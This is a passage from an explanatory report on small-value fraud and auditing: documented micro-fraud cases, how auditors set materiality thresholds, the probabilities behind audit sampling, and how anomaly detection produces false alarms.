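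These figures make some versions of the story look doubtful. Churchill had heard of a programmer at the Bank of Hawaii who collected about $40,000 a month. With monthly rounding, that would take 8 million accounts even at half a cent each, or about seven times the population of Hawaii at the time. Daily rounding would reduce the number to roughly 260,000, which is possible. Another of Whiteside's stories, quoted by Snopes, has an embezzler taking 20 or 30 cents from 300 bank accounts, no more than three times a year from any of them. If the 300 accounts stayed the same, the embezzler could take at most $270 a year.

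Whether the bank would notice depends on its bookkeeping. Drew Lawson, another contributor to the 1993 discussion, argued that a bank that drops the fractions never expects to pay them, so a program that paid them to somebody would make the total interest bill too high, and the bank would soon see the difference. This objection is strong for that kind of bank, but it does not work for the bank in the manual, which carries remainders forward, so the total stays correct. Even there, the programmer's account would show some $300 of extra interest on a balance of $111, and anyone who recalculated the interest would find the fraud at once.

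### Small takings that did happen

In the best-documented large case, unknown fraudsters placed more than $10 million of unauthorised charges on more than 1.3 million payment cards over about four years, according to a filing by the US consumer protection agency, the *Federal Trade Commission's Memorandum in Support of Its Ex Parte Motion* (2010). Each charge was between 20 cents and $10, and most cards received only one. These totals put the average charge under $8, thousands of times larger than the fraction of a cent in the salami-slicing legend.

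The scheme needed extensive organization as well as a program. The fraudsters set up over a hundred fake merchants and recruited at least 14 people in the United States to form companies, open bank accounts and send the money abroad. Most cardholders either did not notice the charge or did not think it worth disputing. Computerwoche's *FTC says scammers stole millions using virtual companies* gives slightly different totals, $9.5 million from 1.35 million cards, and reports that victims noticed only 78,724 of the charges, or about 6%.

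Even this low rate was enough to get the charges stopped, because 6% of a million people is 60,000. More than 1,000 of them complained to the FTC, whose lawyers could see a pattern that no single cardholder could. The FTC then obtained a court order that froze the defendants' assets and stopped the charges.

A smaller scheme took money from companies by collecting the tiny test deposits that a broker may send to check a customer's newly linked bank account. The Justice Department's *Plumas Lake Man Charged with Computer Fraud* (2008) accused Michael Largent of opening or trying to open more than 58,000 brokerage accounts, some in the names of cartoon characters, to collect these deposits. Over about six months, Largent obtained or attempted to obtain more than $50,000, less than a dollar per account. E*TRADE and Charles Schwab each detected the scheme and independently reported it to the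 authorities. According to Channel Daily News, Largent pleaded guilty, and a court sentenced him to 15 months in prison and ordered him to pay $200,000 in restitution.

Kabay's *Salami Fraud* collects several other cases. Prosecutors charged four executives of a Florida car rental franchise with adding five gallons to the recorded size of each fuel tank, which cost at least 47,000 customers between $2 and $15 each from 1988 to 1991, or roughly $94,000 to $705,000 in total. In Los Angeles, prosecutors alleged that four men had fitted petrol pumps with chips that overstated the amount delivered. Drivers exposed the scheme by complaining that they had paid for more petrol than their tanks could hold. Inspectors had trouble proving it because they usually tested five or ten gallons, which the chips measured correctly, so a less predictable test would have helped.

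A fast-food worker in Maryland reprogrammed a till to record $2.99 items as one cent and kept the difference. The worker took $3,600, the difference on about 1,200 sales. Managers blamed faulty equipment until the worker boasted to colleagues.

The legend is partly true. People rarely pursue a loss of a few dollars, so a thief with enough victims can take millions before anyone acts. The story of the bank programmer who gets rich on rounded interest remains unproven, and at half a cent per account the programmer would usually need a very large bank or many years. The legend also has little bearing on a company's own payments, because the company can see them all. A cardholder who lost $8 could not know about a million others, but the example company has all 200,000 of its payments in one set of records and can add them up at any time.

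## How auditors set materiality thresholds

The example company can add up its own small payments whenever it likes. Its external auditor starts from the other end, by deciding how much error the accounts as a whole could contain before they misled a reader. Auditors call this amount overall materiality and derive several smaller thresholds from it. A typical calculation for the example company would be:

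| Threshold | Calculation | Amount | Equivalent in average payments of $3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall materiality | 5% of pre-tax profit of $100 million | $5,000,000 | 1,667 |
| Performance materiality | 75% of overall materiality | $3,750,000 | 1,250 |
| Clearly trivial threshold | 5% of overall materiality | $250,000 | 83 |

All three percentages are conventions, and auditors can depart from them.

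### Choosing a benchmark and a percentage

Auditors usually start by taking a percentage of a benchmark, which is a figure in the accounts that readers care about. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the UK, publishes the British text of the international standard on materiality. That text, *ISA (UK) 320 (Revised June 2016) (Updated September 2025)*, lists pre-tax profit, revenue, gross profit, total expenses and net assets among the possible benchmarks. The choice depends partly on how the company is financed. If it runs entirely on borrowed money, readers may care more about its assets than its profit.

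The standard gives two examples, 5% of pre-tax profit for a manufacturer and 1% of revenue or expenses for a not-for-profit body, and adds that higher or lower percentages may be appropriate. The percentage applied to profit is normally higher because profit is usually a small fraction of revenue.

The US standard, the PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 11* (2010, now AS 2105), contains no percentages. It requires the auditor to set a specific amount after considering the company's earnings and other relevant factors. Under the international standard, a misstatement is material if it "could reasonably be expected to influence the economic decisions of users". The US standard instead follows the Supreme Court, which held that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would have thought it significantly altered the total mix of information. Neither test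 gives a numerical threshold, though "would" sounds stricter than "could".

Much of the numerical guidance therefore comes from the audit firms. The regulator, the FRC, collected eight firms' internal guidance for its *Audit Quality Thematic Review* (2017). The next table applies their ranges for public interest entities, which are mainly listed companies, banks and insurers, to the example company. It leaves out one firm that gave only maximum percentages.

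| Benchmark | Lowest and highest percentages in the firms' guidance | Overall materiality for the example company |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-tax profit of $100 million | 3% to 10% | $3 million to $10 million |
| Revenue of $1 billion | 0.25% to 5% | $2.5 million to $50 million |

A threshold of $50 million would be half of the company's profit, and an auditor would probably struggle to defend it. Auditors could still disagree considerably within the narrower range for profit. Three of the eight firms allowed at most 5% of profit and four others required at least 5%, so $5 million could be one auditor's maximum and another's minimum. The FRC warned that such differences could lead to significantly different audits and even to different conclusions.

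Profit is hard to use as a benchmark when it is small. If the example company's profit fell to $1 million while its revenue stayed at $1 billion, 5% of profit would be $50,000, or about 17 average payments. The auditor would have to look for much smaller errors in a business as large as before. The Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW) discusses this problem in its practical guide *Materiality in the audit of financial statements*. If any error that turns a profit into a loss is material, which seems reasonable, the auditor of a multi-billion-pound business that roughly broke even would need a very low threshold.

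Auditors can avoid this by using revenue, an average of several years' profit, or an adjusted profit that leaves out unusual items. ICAEW accepts averages but warns auditors against choosing one to get the figure they want. Adjustments need the same caution, because adding back costs raises the benchmark and therefore the amount of error the auditor will accept. The FRC found that auditors of companies in the FTSE 350, an index of large companies listed in London, based materiality on adjusted profit more often than on the profit shown in the accounts. It objected to auditors who removed similar write-downs year after year, since recurring costs are a normal part of the business.

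Auditors also set lower thresholds for items that readers watch closely, such as directors' pay and the company's dealings with its directors. They may have to revise the overall materiality threshold during the audit. If the example company's profit turned out to be $60 million instead of $100 million, materiality at 5% would fall from $5 million to $3 million, and the tests already done might not be enough.

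### The margin for errors nobody finds

An auditor who looked only for misstatements of $5 million or more could miss three accounts that each overstated profit by $2 million, even though the $6 million total would be material. Auditors therefore plan their work around a lower figure, called performance materiality. In the example company, the $1.25 million gap between overall materiality and performance materiality allows for errors that the audit misses and errors that management declines to correct. The FRC uses the term "aggregation risk" for the probability that these errors together exceed overall materiality.

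A simple model shows how the lower figure helps. Suppose overall materiality is $5 million and the auditor works to a threshold *T*. Each of five accounts contains one undetected misstatement, equally likely to be anywhere from an understatement of *T* to an overstatement of *T*.

| Working threshold *T* | Share of overall materiality | Chance that the five errors add up to more than $5 million in either direction |
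|---|---|---|
| $5.00 million | 100% | 45% |
| $3.75 million | 75% | 31% |
| $3.25 million | 65% | 24% |
| $2.50 million | 50% | 12% |

These chances are much higher than in a real audit, because most accounts do not contain errors that large. But the model shows why an auditor who expects more errors would choose a lower percentage. The model also relies on the errors partly cancelling out. If managers had pushed all five accounts upwards, by anything from zero to $2.5 million each, the total would exceed $5 million more than three-quarters of the time. Performance materiality therefore protects better against honest mistakes than against managers who want profit to look higher.

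Auditors set performance materiality below overall materiality and call the reduction a haircut. Its size depends on the quality of the company's controls and the company's record of past misstatements. In 2017 the eight firms' guidance allowed performance materiality from 40% to 90% of the overall figure, and five firms capped it at 75%. Three firms recommended a lower figure in the first year of an audit, when the auditor knows the company less well, and the FRC considered this good practice.

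The auditor then applies this figure to individual accounts, where it becomes tolerable misstatement, the largest error the auditor can accept in that account. A lower tolerable misstatement generally means testing more items. Under the PCAOB's standard, auditors go straight from overall materiality to tolerable misstatement, without a separate performance materiality stage, but the purpose is the same. They must set tolerable misstatement below overall materiality, and low enough that undetected and uncorrected errors are unlikely to add up to a material one. For the example company's $600 million of payments, the auditor might use the full $3.75 million, about 0.6% of their value, and choose a smaller amount for an account that had been wrong before.

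### Errors too small to list

Auditors keep a list of the misstatements they find and ask management to correct them. They may leave out clearly trivial ones, and can set an amount below which every misstatement counts as trivial. All eight firms in the FRC's review set this amount between zero and 5% of overall materiality, so their guidance would allow at most $250,000 at the example company.

"Clearly trivial" is a stricter test than "not material". Under the PCAOB's *AS 2810*, clearly trivial matters must be of a smaller order of magnitude than materiality and inconsequential both individually and together. If the auditor has any doubt about whether an item is clearly trivial, it goes on the list of misstatements. The international standard uses very similar wording.

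The requirement to consider errors together is harder to meet. At the example company, 21 misstatements of $240,000 in the same direction would total $5.04 million, more than overall materiality, although each is below the trivial threshold. The PCAOB therefore requires auditors to set this threshold low enough that errors below it could not be material when combined with other errors, including undetected ones. An auditor who keeps finding $200,000 errors in one account should not dismiss each one separately.

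Even the lowest of these thresholds is high relative to small thefts. The false $40,000 invoice described earlier misstated first-year profit by at most $32,000, about an eighth of the trivial threshold.

### Thresholds at three British companies

Auditors of listed British companies must publish the materiality figure they used and explain how they applied it. The figures below come from the annual reports of Brooks Macdonald, a wealth manager (*Annual Report and Accounts* for 2025); NCC Group, a cyber security business (*Annual report and accounts* for 2025); and Tesco, a supermarket group (*Annual Report and Financial Statements 2026*, 2026).

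| Company | Overall materiality | Basis | Performance materiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brooks Macdonald | £1,154,800 | 5% of adjusted pre-tax profit | £866,100 (75%) |
| NCC Group | £3,000,000 | 1% of revenue | £2,250,000 (75%) |
| Tesco | £125,000,000 | 4.74% of adjusted pre-tax profit, or 0.17% of revenue | £81,250,000 (65%) |
| The example company | $5,000,000 | 5% of pre-tax profit, or 0.5% of revenue | $3,750,000 (75%) |

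The choice of benchmark makes a large difference to the threshold. Relative to revenue, NCC Group's threshold is about six times as large as Tesco's. One per cent of revenue equals 5% of profit only at a company with a 20% profit margin. With a 5% profit margin, a company with NCC Group's revenue of about £300 million would earn £15 million, and a £3 million threshold would be 20% of its profit. NCC Group's auditor tried rule-of-thumb percentages on several benchmarks before deciding that 1% of revenue suited the scale of the business.

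Adjustments to profit also affect the threshold. Brooks Macdonald's threshold implies an adjusted profit of about £23.1 million. According to the company's report, the auditor added back £8.7 million of costs that it regarded as non-recurring, mostly from acquisitions and reorganisation, and removed a £3.1 million tax refund. That suggests a profit of about £17.5 million before the adjustments, which would make the threshold 6.6% of unadjusted profit. Tesco's £125 million threshold is 5.2% of the £2,403 million pre-tax profit in its accounts.

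Tesco's threshold was also £125 million the year before, when adjusted profit was slightly higher and the percentage was 4.67%. The auditor appears to have kept a round number and let the percentage move. It set performance materiality at only 65% partly because Tesco's retail computer systems had weaknesses, some of which remained for at least part of the year. NCC Group's auditor chose 75%, the middle of its normal range, after considering past misstatements and the effectiveness of controls.

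Two of the auditors' reports also give the amount above which the auditor would report a misstatement to the audit committee. It was £150,000 at NCC Group and £6.25 million at Tesco, in each case 5% of overall materiality. Tesco's auditor would therefore not report a £6 million misstatement to the audit committee on size alone, though it exceeds the combined overall materiality of Brooks Macdonald and NCC Group.

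A large group's auditor also sets a threshold for each part of the business, and these thresholds do not have to add up to the overall figure. At Brooks Macdonald, they ranged from £770,000 to £1,097,050. Any two of them add up to more than the group's threshold of £1,154,800, so the auditor evidently did not expect every part's accounts to be wrong by the maximum amount in the same direction.

### How closely auditors follow the 5% rule

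US auditors do not have to publish their materiality thresholds, but the PCAOB sees them when it inspects audits. In *Auditors' Quantitative Materiality Judgments*, Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper (2019) used data from these inspections to study the thresholds auditors chose. Their sample covered 4,284 annual audits of 2,150 clients of the eight largest audit firms between 2005 and 2015.

They found that 5% of pre-tax income was the most common benchmark, but thresholds varied substantially around it. Auditors used different benchmarks, adjusted them in different ways and applied different percentages. Income, revenue and assets together explained about 90% of the variation in the thresholds' dollar amounts, and the weight of each depended on circumstances such as the client's financial performance.

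The 90% figure is consistent with auditors using considerable judgement. A company a thousand times larger than another will have a far higher threshold under almost any method, so size would explain most of the variation even if auditors often disagreed by a factor of two about similar companies. Those disagreements are the ones that matter to someone reading one company's accounts.

Choudhary and colleagues measured how loose each threshold was by where it fell within a normal range for that client. Auditors with looser thresholds worked fewer hours, charged less and proposed smaller corrections. In extreme cases, their clients were also more likely to have to restate (correct and republish) their accounts later.

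The corrections were probably smaller because some auditors with very loose thresholds missed errors. Auditors may instead have given looser thresholds to clients with more accurate accounts, but the restatements make this less likely, since more accurate accounts should need fewer of them. The study reports an association and cannot rule out other causes. The PCAOB also picks audits for inspection partly because it expects problems, so the sample may not represent all audits, though the researchers tested for this and thought it a limited concern.

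British evidence is consistent with this. Goh, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Auditor Materiality Threshold and Audit Quality*, found that companies with lower thresholds made smaller discretionary accruals, which are accounting adjustments that leave room for managers' judgement. These companies were also less likely to just meet or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts, a pattern that can indicate that managers have adjusted the figures slightly.

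De Ines Anton and Nguyen, in *Audit materiality and cost of debt*, collected 5,316 published thresholds from British and Irish companies between 2013 and 2020. Almost three-quarters were based on pre-tax profit or an adjusted version of it. The most common choice was again 5%, particularly among clients of the large audit firms, though many auditors used other percentages. Thresholds became more alike and gradually fell over the period, so auditors were, if anything, becoming stricter.

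Managers can tolerate larger errors than the auditors' 5% rule of thumb implies. Acito, Burks and Johnson (2019), in *The Materiality of Accounting Errors*, read correspondence in which the SEC questioned companies about accounting errors. In most of the cases they reviewed, managers had judged an error immaterial although it exceeded 5% of earnings, often in more than one period. This shows that errors above 5% are not always corrected, but because these cases had caught the SEC's attention, they do not show how managers treat errors in general.

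### Whether to publish the thresholds

The UK and the Netherlands require auditors to publish materiality thresholds, but the United States does not. The main argument for publication is that readers can see how precise an audit was. Without the figures, an investor comparing two companies of similar size would not know that one auditor had used a threshold of £5 million and the other £10 million.

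Some readers use the published thresholds. De Ines Anton and Nguyen found that companies with unusually high thresholds paid more to borrow, after allowing for other factors. The effect was concentrated among companies with above-average audit fees, perhaps because the high threshold made lenders doubt that a high fee meant a thorough audit. *Mandatorily Disclosed Materiality Thresholds, their Determinants, and their Association with Earnings Multiples* reports that, once auditors published the figures, companies with high and low thresholds differed less in the price investors paid for each pound of profit.

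Publishing thresholds also helps directors question their auditors. The FRC spoke to 36 audit committee chairs, four of whom had compared their company's threshold with those in competitors' audit reports. One committee's challenge led the auditor to lower its threshold and raise its fee. Published figures can also reveal weak controls, as the explanation of Tesco's 65% does.

Many investors still misunderstand materiality figures, and a common mistake is to think that all firms calculate them by one standard method. In *Investors welcome auditor transparency on materiality and seek improved explanation*, the FRC reported that investors and audit committees wanted auditors to explain thresholds set above the industry norm, or below it because of weak controls.

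The main argument against publishing materiality thresholds is that managers learn how large a misstatement they might get past the auditor. The PCAOB decided not to require disclosure partly for this reason, according to Accounting Today's *Some audit disclosures may prompt companies to manipulate earnings*. The article covers a study by Wellmeyer, Pincus and Yao (2025), *Do client managers strategically manage earnings in response to auditors' quantitative materiality threshold disclosures?*, and reports that disclosure could be encouraging some British companies to manipulate their profits.

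Disclosing the threshold may also discourage people from reporting manipulation. Festa, Holderness and colleagues (2024), in *The Unintended Consequences of Audit Materiality Disclosures on Whistleblowing Intentions*, ran an experiment that varied whether participants saw the auditor's threshold and whether the manipulation was above or below it. Seeing the threshold made people significantly less willing to report a manipulation below it, but did not affect their willingness to report one above it. The experiment measured intentions, and people may act differently when a real colleague is involved. The result is still worrying, because tips can reveal what an audit is not designed to find.

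Secrecy offers less protection than the first argument implies, because anyone who knows the 5% convention and the company's profit can make a fair guess at the threshold. *Qualitative audit materiality and earnings management* (2012) reports that US companies were more likely to meet or beat analysts' forecasts when the manipulation needed to do so was smaller than the usual materiality figure, even though their auditors did not publish their thresholds. Accounting Today cites the scandals at the American companies HealthSouth and Waste Management as examples of managers using many small misstatements to improve reported results.

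Publishing the threshold would most help a manager who wants to inflate profit by a few million dollars. At the example company, such a manager could already infer from the firms' ranges that the threshold was probably between $3 million and $10 million, and a published figure of $5 million would remove much of the doubt. It would not help an employee with a false $40,000 invoice, which is far below any threshold the auditor might plausibly choose. The manager would still not learn which accounts or payments the auditor planned to examine, and auditors can treat a deliberate misstatement as material even when it is well below the published amount.

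The case for publishing the thresholds seems stronger than the case against, because lenders and directors use the figures and determined insiders can largely work them out anyway. A company can reduce the effect on whistleblowers by telling staff that the auditor's threshold does not change what they should report.

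## What an audit sample can catch

After setting tolerable misstatement, the largest error acceptable in one account, at $3.75 million, the example company's auditor decides how many of the 200,000 payments to examine. Auditors usually examine a few dozen, or at most a few hundred. A large enough sample will probably reveal errors totalling $3.75 million, but it can easily miss errors that total much less.

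### The audit risk model

Auditors do not rely on a sample alone. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US standard on audit sampling, multiplies together the inherent, control and detection risks described earlier, with detection risk split into two parts (AP and TD):

AR = IR × CR × AP × TD

- AR is audit risk, the chance that a misstatement as large as the tolerable amount remains after all the auditor's work.
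- IR is inherent risk (such a misstatement occurs) and CR is control risk (the company's controls miss it).
- AP is the chance that analytical procedures, such as comparing this year's spending with last year's, and other relevant tests fail to reveal it.
- TD is the chance that the auditor's test of details, the examination of individual items, fails to reveal it.

To plan a sample, the auditor chooses an acceptable AR, judges IR, CR and AP, and solves for TD. In the standard's example, AR is 5%, IR is 100%, CR is 50% and AP is 30%, so TD is 0.05 / (1.0 × 0.5 × 0.3), or 33%. The auditor can accept a one-in-three chance that the sample will miss a misstatement of tolerable size because they expect the other checks to catch most such misstatements.

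The standard's table gives the allowable TD for other combinations, again with AR at 5% and IR at 100%:

| Control risk (CR) | AP of 10% | AP of 30% | AP of 50% | AP of 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Sample may be unnecessary | Sample may be unnecessary | Sample may be unnecessary | 50% |
| 30% | Sample may be unnecessary | 55% | 33% | 16% |
| 50% | Sample may be unnecessary | 33% | 20% | 10% |
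| 100% | 50% | 16% | 10% | 5% |

The percentages in the formula are judgements. The AICPA's *Audit sampling* (1983), a guide from the US accountants' professional body, suggests a control risk of 20% to 70% where auditors can place moderate reliance on controls. With AP at 50%, a control risk of 20% allows a TD of 50%, but a control risk of 70% allows only 14%, which would require a sample almost three times as large.

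Every term in the formula concerns misstatements as large as the tolerable amount. At the example company, an audit risk of 5% is a 5% risk of missing a $3.75 million misstatement. The auditor does not choose an acceptable risk of missing a $250,000 misstatement, and the formula does not give one. Low control risk is also weak evidence about small payments, because controls that would almost always stop a $3.75 million error may let a $150 payment through without review.

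### Fraud that defeats several checks at once

AS 2315 describes these as independent risks, meaning that the failure of one check does not make the next more likely to fail. This is doubtful for fraud, because a manager who can override a control may also supply the documents that the auditor examines and the explanations for unusual totals. The PCAOB's standard on audit risk warns that a poor control environment can affect many accounts at once, and that such risks may matter especially for fraud.

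Suppose one in five misstatements of tolerable size is a fraud hidden well enough to get past every check. The average failure rates could still be 50% for the controls, 30% for analytical procedures and 33% for the sample. Multiplying these rates gives 5%, but the auditor would miss at least 20% of the misstatements.

The formula can still hold despite this objection. The standard defines AP and TD as the chances of failure given that the earlier checks have failed, and multiplying conditional chances is correct whether or not the checks are independent. But auditors have to estimate those conditional chances, which is much harder. In the example, if the controls and the analytical procedures worked independently on everything except hidden frauds, those frauds would make up about 84% of the misstatements that got past both. The true TD would therefore be at least 84%, however large the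 sample.

The standard does not present the model as a complete formula, and the AICPA guide calls the model's result "only a general indication" of a suitable risk level. An auditor who distrusts the controls can set control risk at 100% and take a larger sample. These precautions make the model reasonable for planning a search for honest mistakes, but they do not show that the chance of missing a large fraud is close to 5%.

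### The chance of finding one bad payment

Suppose that a share *p* of all payments is bad and the auditor picks *n* of them at random. The chance that any one pick is good is 1 − *p*. If the sample is a small part of the total, the chance that all *n* are good is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one bad payment is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

AS 2315 gives an example of an auditor testing a control, such as a required approval. The auditor will tolerate failures of the control on up to 5% of payments, and finds none in a sample of 60. The standard allows the auditor to conclude that the risk of a true failure rate above 5% is acceptably low. If the true rate were exactly 5%, a sample of 60 would contain no failures 4.6% of the time (0.95⁶⁰).

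Two or more failures in the 60 could lead the auditor to the opposite conclusion. The example does not cover the case of exactly one failure. If the true failure rate were 5%, a sample of 60 would contain one failure or none about 19% of the time, so a cautious auditor who found one would probably want more evidence.

At the example company, a 5% tolerable rate allows for control failures on up to 10,000 payments. A payment with no recorded approval may still be proper, so under the standard the auditor expects fewer misstatements than control failures. But a test designed to detect a 5% failure rate is poor at finding rare events. If one payment in 1,000 is bad, a sample of 60 has only a 5.8% chance of including at least one bad payment.

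| Share of payments that are bad | Bad payments among 200,000 | Chance of finding one in 22 items | In 60 items | In 3,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10,000 | 68% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 2,000 | 20% | 45% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 200 | 2.2% | 5.8% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 20 | 0.2% | 0.6% | 26% |

Real control tests use sample sizes closer to the smaller ones. *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies* (Christensen, Elder and Glover, 2015) surveyed sampling experts at the Big Four and two other international audit firms. Their answers imply samples of 22 to 59 items for controls. A sample of 22 with no failures gives 90% confidence that the failure rate is below 10%.

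The sample size an auditor needs hardly depends on the size of the company, unless the company has very few payments. If one payment in 1,000 is bad, a sample of 60 has a 5.8% chance of including a bad one. That chance is the same for a company with 20,000 payments as for one with 2 million, even though the larger company has 100 times as many bad payments.

### Picking dollars instead of payments

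Auditors who test amounts of money rather than controls often use monetary-unit sampling, which was the dominant method among the firms that Christensen and colleagues surveyed. Every dollar has an equal chance of selection, so a $30,000 payment is ten times as likely to be selected as a $3,000 payment. The auditor examines the whole payment that contains each selected dollar.

The auditor usually keeps a running total of the payments and selects a dollar at regular intervals from a random starting point. If the auditor expects no errors, the interval is tolerable misstatement divided by a reliability factor, which is 3 for a 5% risk of missing a misstatement of tolerable size. With that factor, the sample would contain three dollars from such a misstatement on average, and the chance that it contains none is *e*⁻³, or about 5%.

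At the example company, the interval is $3.75 million / 3 = $1.25 million. The $600 million of payments contains 480 intervals, so the auditor examines 480 items. If the random start is $400,000, these are the payments containing the 400,000th dollar, the 1,650,000th, the 2,900,000th and so on. The sample always includes any payment of $1.25 million or more, while a $3,000 payment has a 0.24% chance of selection.

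If $250,000 of the $600 million is misdirected, spread over many payments, the sample of 480 dollars has a 1 − (1 − 0.25/600)⁴⁸⁰, or 18%, chance of including at least one misdirected dollar. If $1 million is misdirected, the chance is 55%.

The sample can be much smaller if the auditor has other evidence. Two combinations in the risk table allow a TD of 50%, which gives a reliability factor of 0.693 and a sample of 111 items. (The guide rounds the factor to 0.70, which gives 112.) One surveyed firm accepts only 30% confidence, a TD of 70%, when it considers analytical procedures effective and both inherent and control risk low. That would require 58 items.

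| Misdirected funds in the year | Chance that 480 items include some | Chance that 111 items include some | Chance that 58 items include some |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | 3.1% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| $250,000 | 18% | 4.5% | 2.4% |
| $1,000,000 | 55% | 17% | 9.2% |
| $3,750,000 | 95% | 50% | 30% |

The smaller samples are more realistic. Most of the firms' tests of details covered between 10 and 100 items. An expert at one firm said the firm does not typically use sampling to test income statement accounts, which include most running costs. An auditor following that practice might not take a random sample of the example company's expenses.

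Splitting a purchase can avoid an approval limit, but it does not reduce the chance of detection by this method, because that chance depends on the total amount. It is 18% whether the $250,000 is split into 50 payments or 5,000. But the example company's 120,000 payments under $500 total only $18 million, so about 14 of the 480 selected dollars would fall among them. An auditor who wanted to know how well the company handles small payments would need a separate sample.

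Repeated audits also improve the odds of catching a bad payment. If bad payments total $250,000 a year for five years and the auditor draws a fresh sample of 480 each year, the chance that at least one sample includes a bad payment is 63%. With samples of 111, it is about 21%.

### What the calculation assumes

These figures measure only sampling risk, the risk that an auditor reaches a different conclusion from a sample than from the same test of every item. AS 2315 calls all other audit risk nonsampling risk. For example, an auditor may choose the wrong test, or examine a false document and fail to recognise it. The standard states that proper planning and supervision can make this risk negligible, and its risk model assumes that the risk is negligible.

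Auditors probably won't recognise every fraudulent payment they examine. An auditor who picks the false $40,000 consulting invoice will find an invoice, an approval and a bank payment that all agree. Recognising the fraud takes a further step, such as asking to see the consultant's work. If auditors recognised only half of the bad payments they examined, the chance of finding the $250,000 in a sample of 480 items would fall from 18% to about 10%, and the chance of finding the $1 million would fall from 55% to 33%.

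The table also assumes that each bad payment is wholly false. If the company instead lost $250,000 through 10% overcharges, these would affect $2.5 million of payments, and the sample would include at least one overcharged payment 86% of the time. To notice the overcharge, the auditor would still have to compare the price with a contract or a market price.

The sample also has to be random. Five of the six surveyed firms allowed auditors to use haphazard selection in control tests, which means choosing items without any particular plan. Christensen and colleagues cite some evidence that people struggle to choose items this way without bias, and point out that drawing a random sample in a spreadsheet is easy. Even a random sample of recorded payments can't reveal anything missing from the records, such as an unpaid bill that nobody entered.

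### When the sample does contain a bad payment

Auditors estimate the total error by scaling up what they find. If a sample of one item in 20 contains $3,000 of overstatements, the estimate for all the items is $60,000. With monetary-unit sampling, the auditor treats a wholly false payment of $3,000 as if its entire sampling interval, $1.25 million at the example company, were false. In the AICPA guide's tables, the reliability factor also rises from 3.00 to 4.75 after one such error. The auditor could then be 95% confident only that the total error was below $5.94 million, which is above the tolerable $3.75 million.

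One small false payment can therefore force the auditor to do considerably more work, if the auditor treats it as a misstatement. The consulting invoice might not count as one, because it leaves the profit figure correct. But under AS 2315, auditors who discover fraud must ordinarily consider wider implications than they would for an honest mistake.

An expert told Christensen and colleagues that audit teams sometimes fail to scale up an error from the sample to the whole population because it looks small. One firm forbids its auditors to treat an error as an isolated case, while another lets them do so without consulting anyone outside the team. The first policy is safer, since an auditor who has looked at 480 payments out of 200,000 has little basis for calling an error isolated.

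### Testing every transaction

In many audits before the twentieth century, auditors examined every transaction. They turned to samples as American companies grew. Computers have made complete coverage practical again for some tests, such as matching every payment with its order and invoice. This removes sampling risk, but it does not detect a false invoice that matches a false order.

The PCAOB's *Amendments Related to Aspects of Designing and Performing Audit Procedures* (2024) set new rules for US auditors who use software to analyse electronic records. Under the SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Order Granting Approval of Amendments* (2024), the rules apply to audits of fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. For companies that report by calendar year, the 2026 audit is the first affected.

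The amendments mainly concern what auditors do with the results such software produces. They do not require auditors to use it or deal specifically with AI. A search of every transaction may flag dozens or hundreds of items, and the auditor has to determine whether these indicate misstatements or weak controls. The auditor can sometimes deal with similar items as a group, for instance if exchange rates explain all the differences between a set of invoices and payments. An auditor who tests only selected items must also consider whether the rest could contain a material misstatement.

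Some commenters asked whether testing every transaction and flagging none would be sufficient evidence. The PCAOB declined to give a general answer because circumstances vary. In its example, software matches the quantities a company invoiced with the quantities it shipped. Both figures come from the company, so the auditor may still need to examine a sample of outside documents, such as customers' purchase orders.

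Companies often hold those outside documents electronically and could alter them before the auditor sees them. The amendments therefore require auditors to test for changes or to test the controls over the documents. Several audit firms feared that they would have to check every item, but the SEC said they could base the work on risk. In its *Letter to the PCAOB Requesting Deferral of the Effective Date* (2025), the Center for Audit Quality, an industry group, still considered the requirement unclear and asked for a delay. The PCAOB responded that September with guidance, its *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025). Its summary of the amendments shows no change to the effective date.

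According to the 2024 release, auditors use these tools mainly to decide where the risks are. When testing transactions with them, auditors concentrate on areas such as revenue, inventory and journal entries (the individual entries in a company's books). The release does not list ordinary supplier payments, although some may come up in tests of journal entries.

### False alarms

A matching test gives a definite answer, but many bad payments match their documents and pass it. Auditors can look for these with anomaly detection, in which software learns what ordinary entries look like and flags or ranks the unusual ones. When bad payments are rare, most of the entries it flags are innocent.

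Suppose a company makes 1 million payments, of which 100 are bad. The software flags 90 of the bad ones and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. That produces 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than 1 in 100 flagged payments are bad.

| Share of good payments wrongly flagged | False alarms | Bad payments flagged | Share of flagged payments that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 90 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 90 | 8.3% |
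| 0.01% | 100 | 90 | 47% |

At $10 a review, checking all 10,089 flagged payments in the first row would cost about $101,000, or $1,121 for each bad payment found. That would be worthwhile if the bad payments averaged $3,000 and the company could recover the money, but not if they averaged $150. At half an hour a review, an auditor would need about 5,000 hours to check all the flagged payments.

The list is still far better than a random sample. An auditor who picked 480 of the flagged payments at random would have about a 99% chance of finding at least one bad payment, compared with 4.7% for 480 picked from the whole million. But a reviewer who expects more than 99 false alarms for every real problem may stop looking carefully, and the calculation assumes that the software flags 90% of the bad payments.

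Simple rules have a similar problem. For *Anomaly Detection in General Ledger Data*, Gronewald, Rombach and colleagues (2026) built an artificial set of 51,076 transactions containing 573 anomalies. One of their four rules selected the 1,000 largest entries, so at least 427 of its results were false alarms. The others flagged large cash payments, late entries, and entries made at weekends or outside working hours.

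The researchers combined the rules with machine learning to reduce false alarms. One of their approaches keeps only the entries that both methods flag. This should shorten the list, but it cannot find an anomaly that either method misses. They expected their approaches to reduce missed anomalies too. That is more plausible for the second approach, where the software learns from the rules' results.

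### High scores and blind spots

A high success rate can also mislead. Gronewald, Scherer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Machine learning for journal entry testing*, planted five types of anomaly in four real companies' ledgers, the largest of which had about 280,000 entries. They then checked which anomalies each detector ranked near the top, since an auditor has time to review only the top entries.

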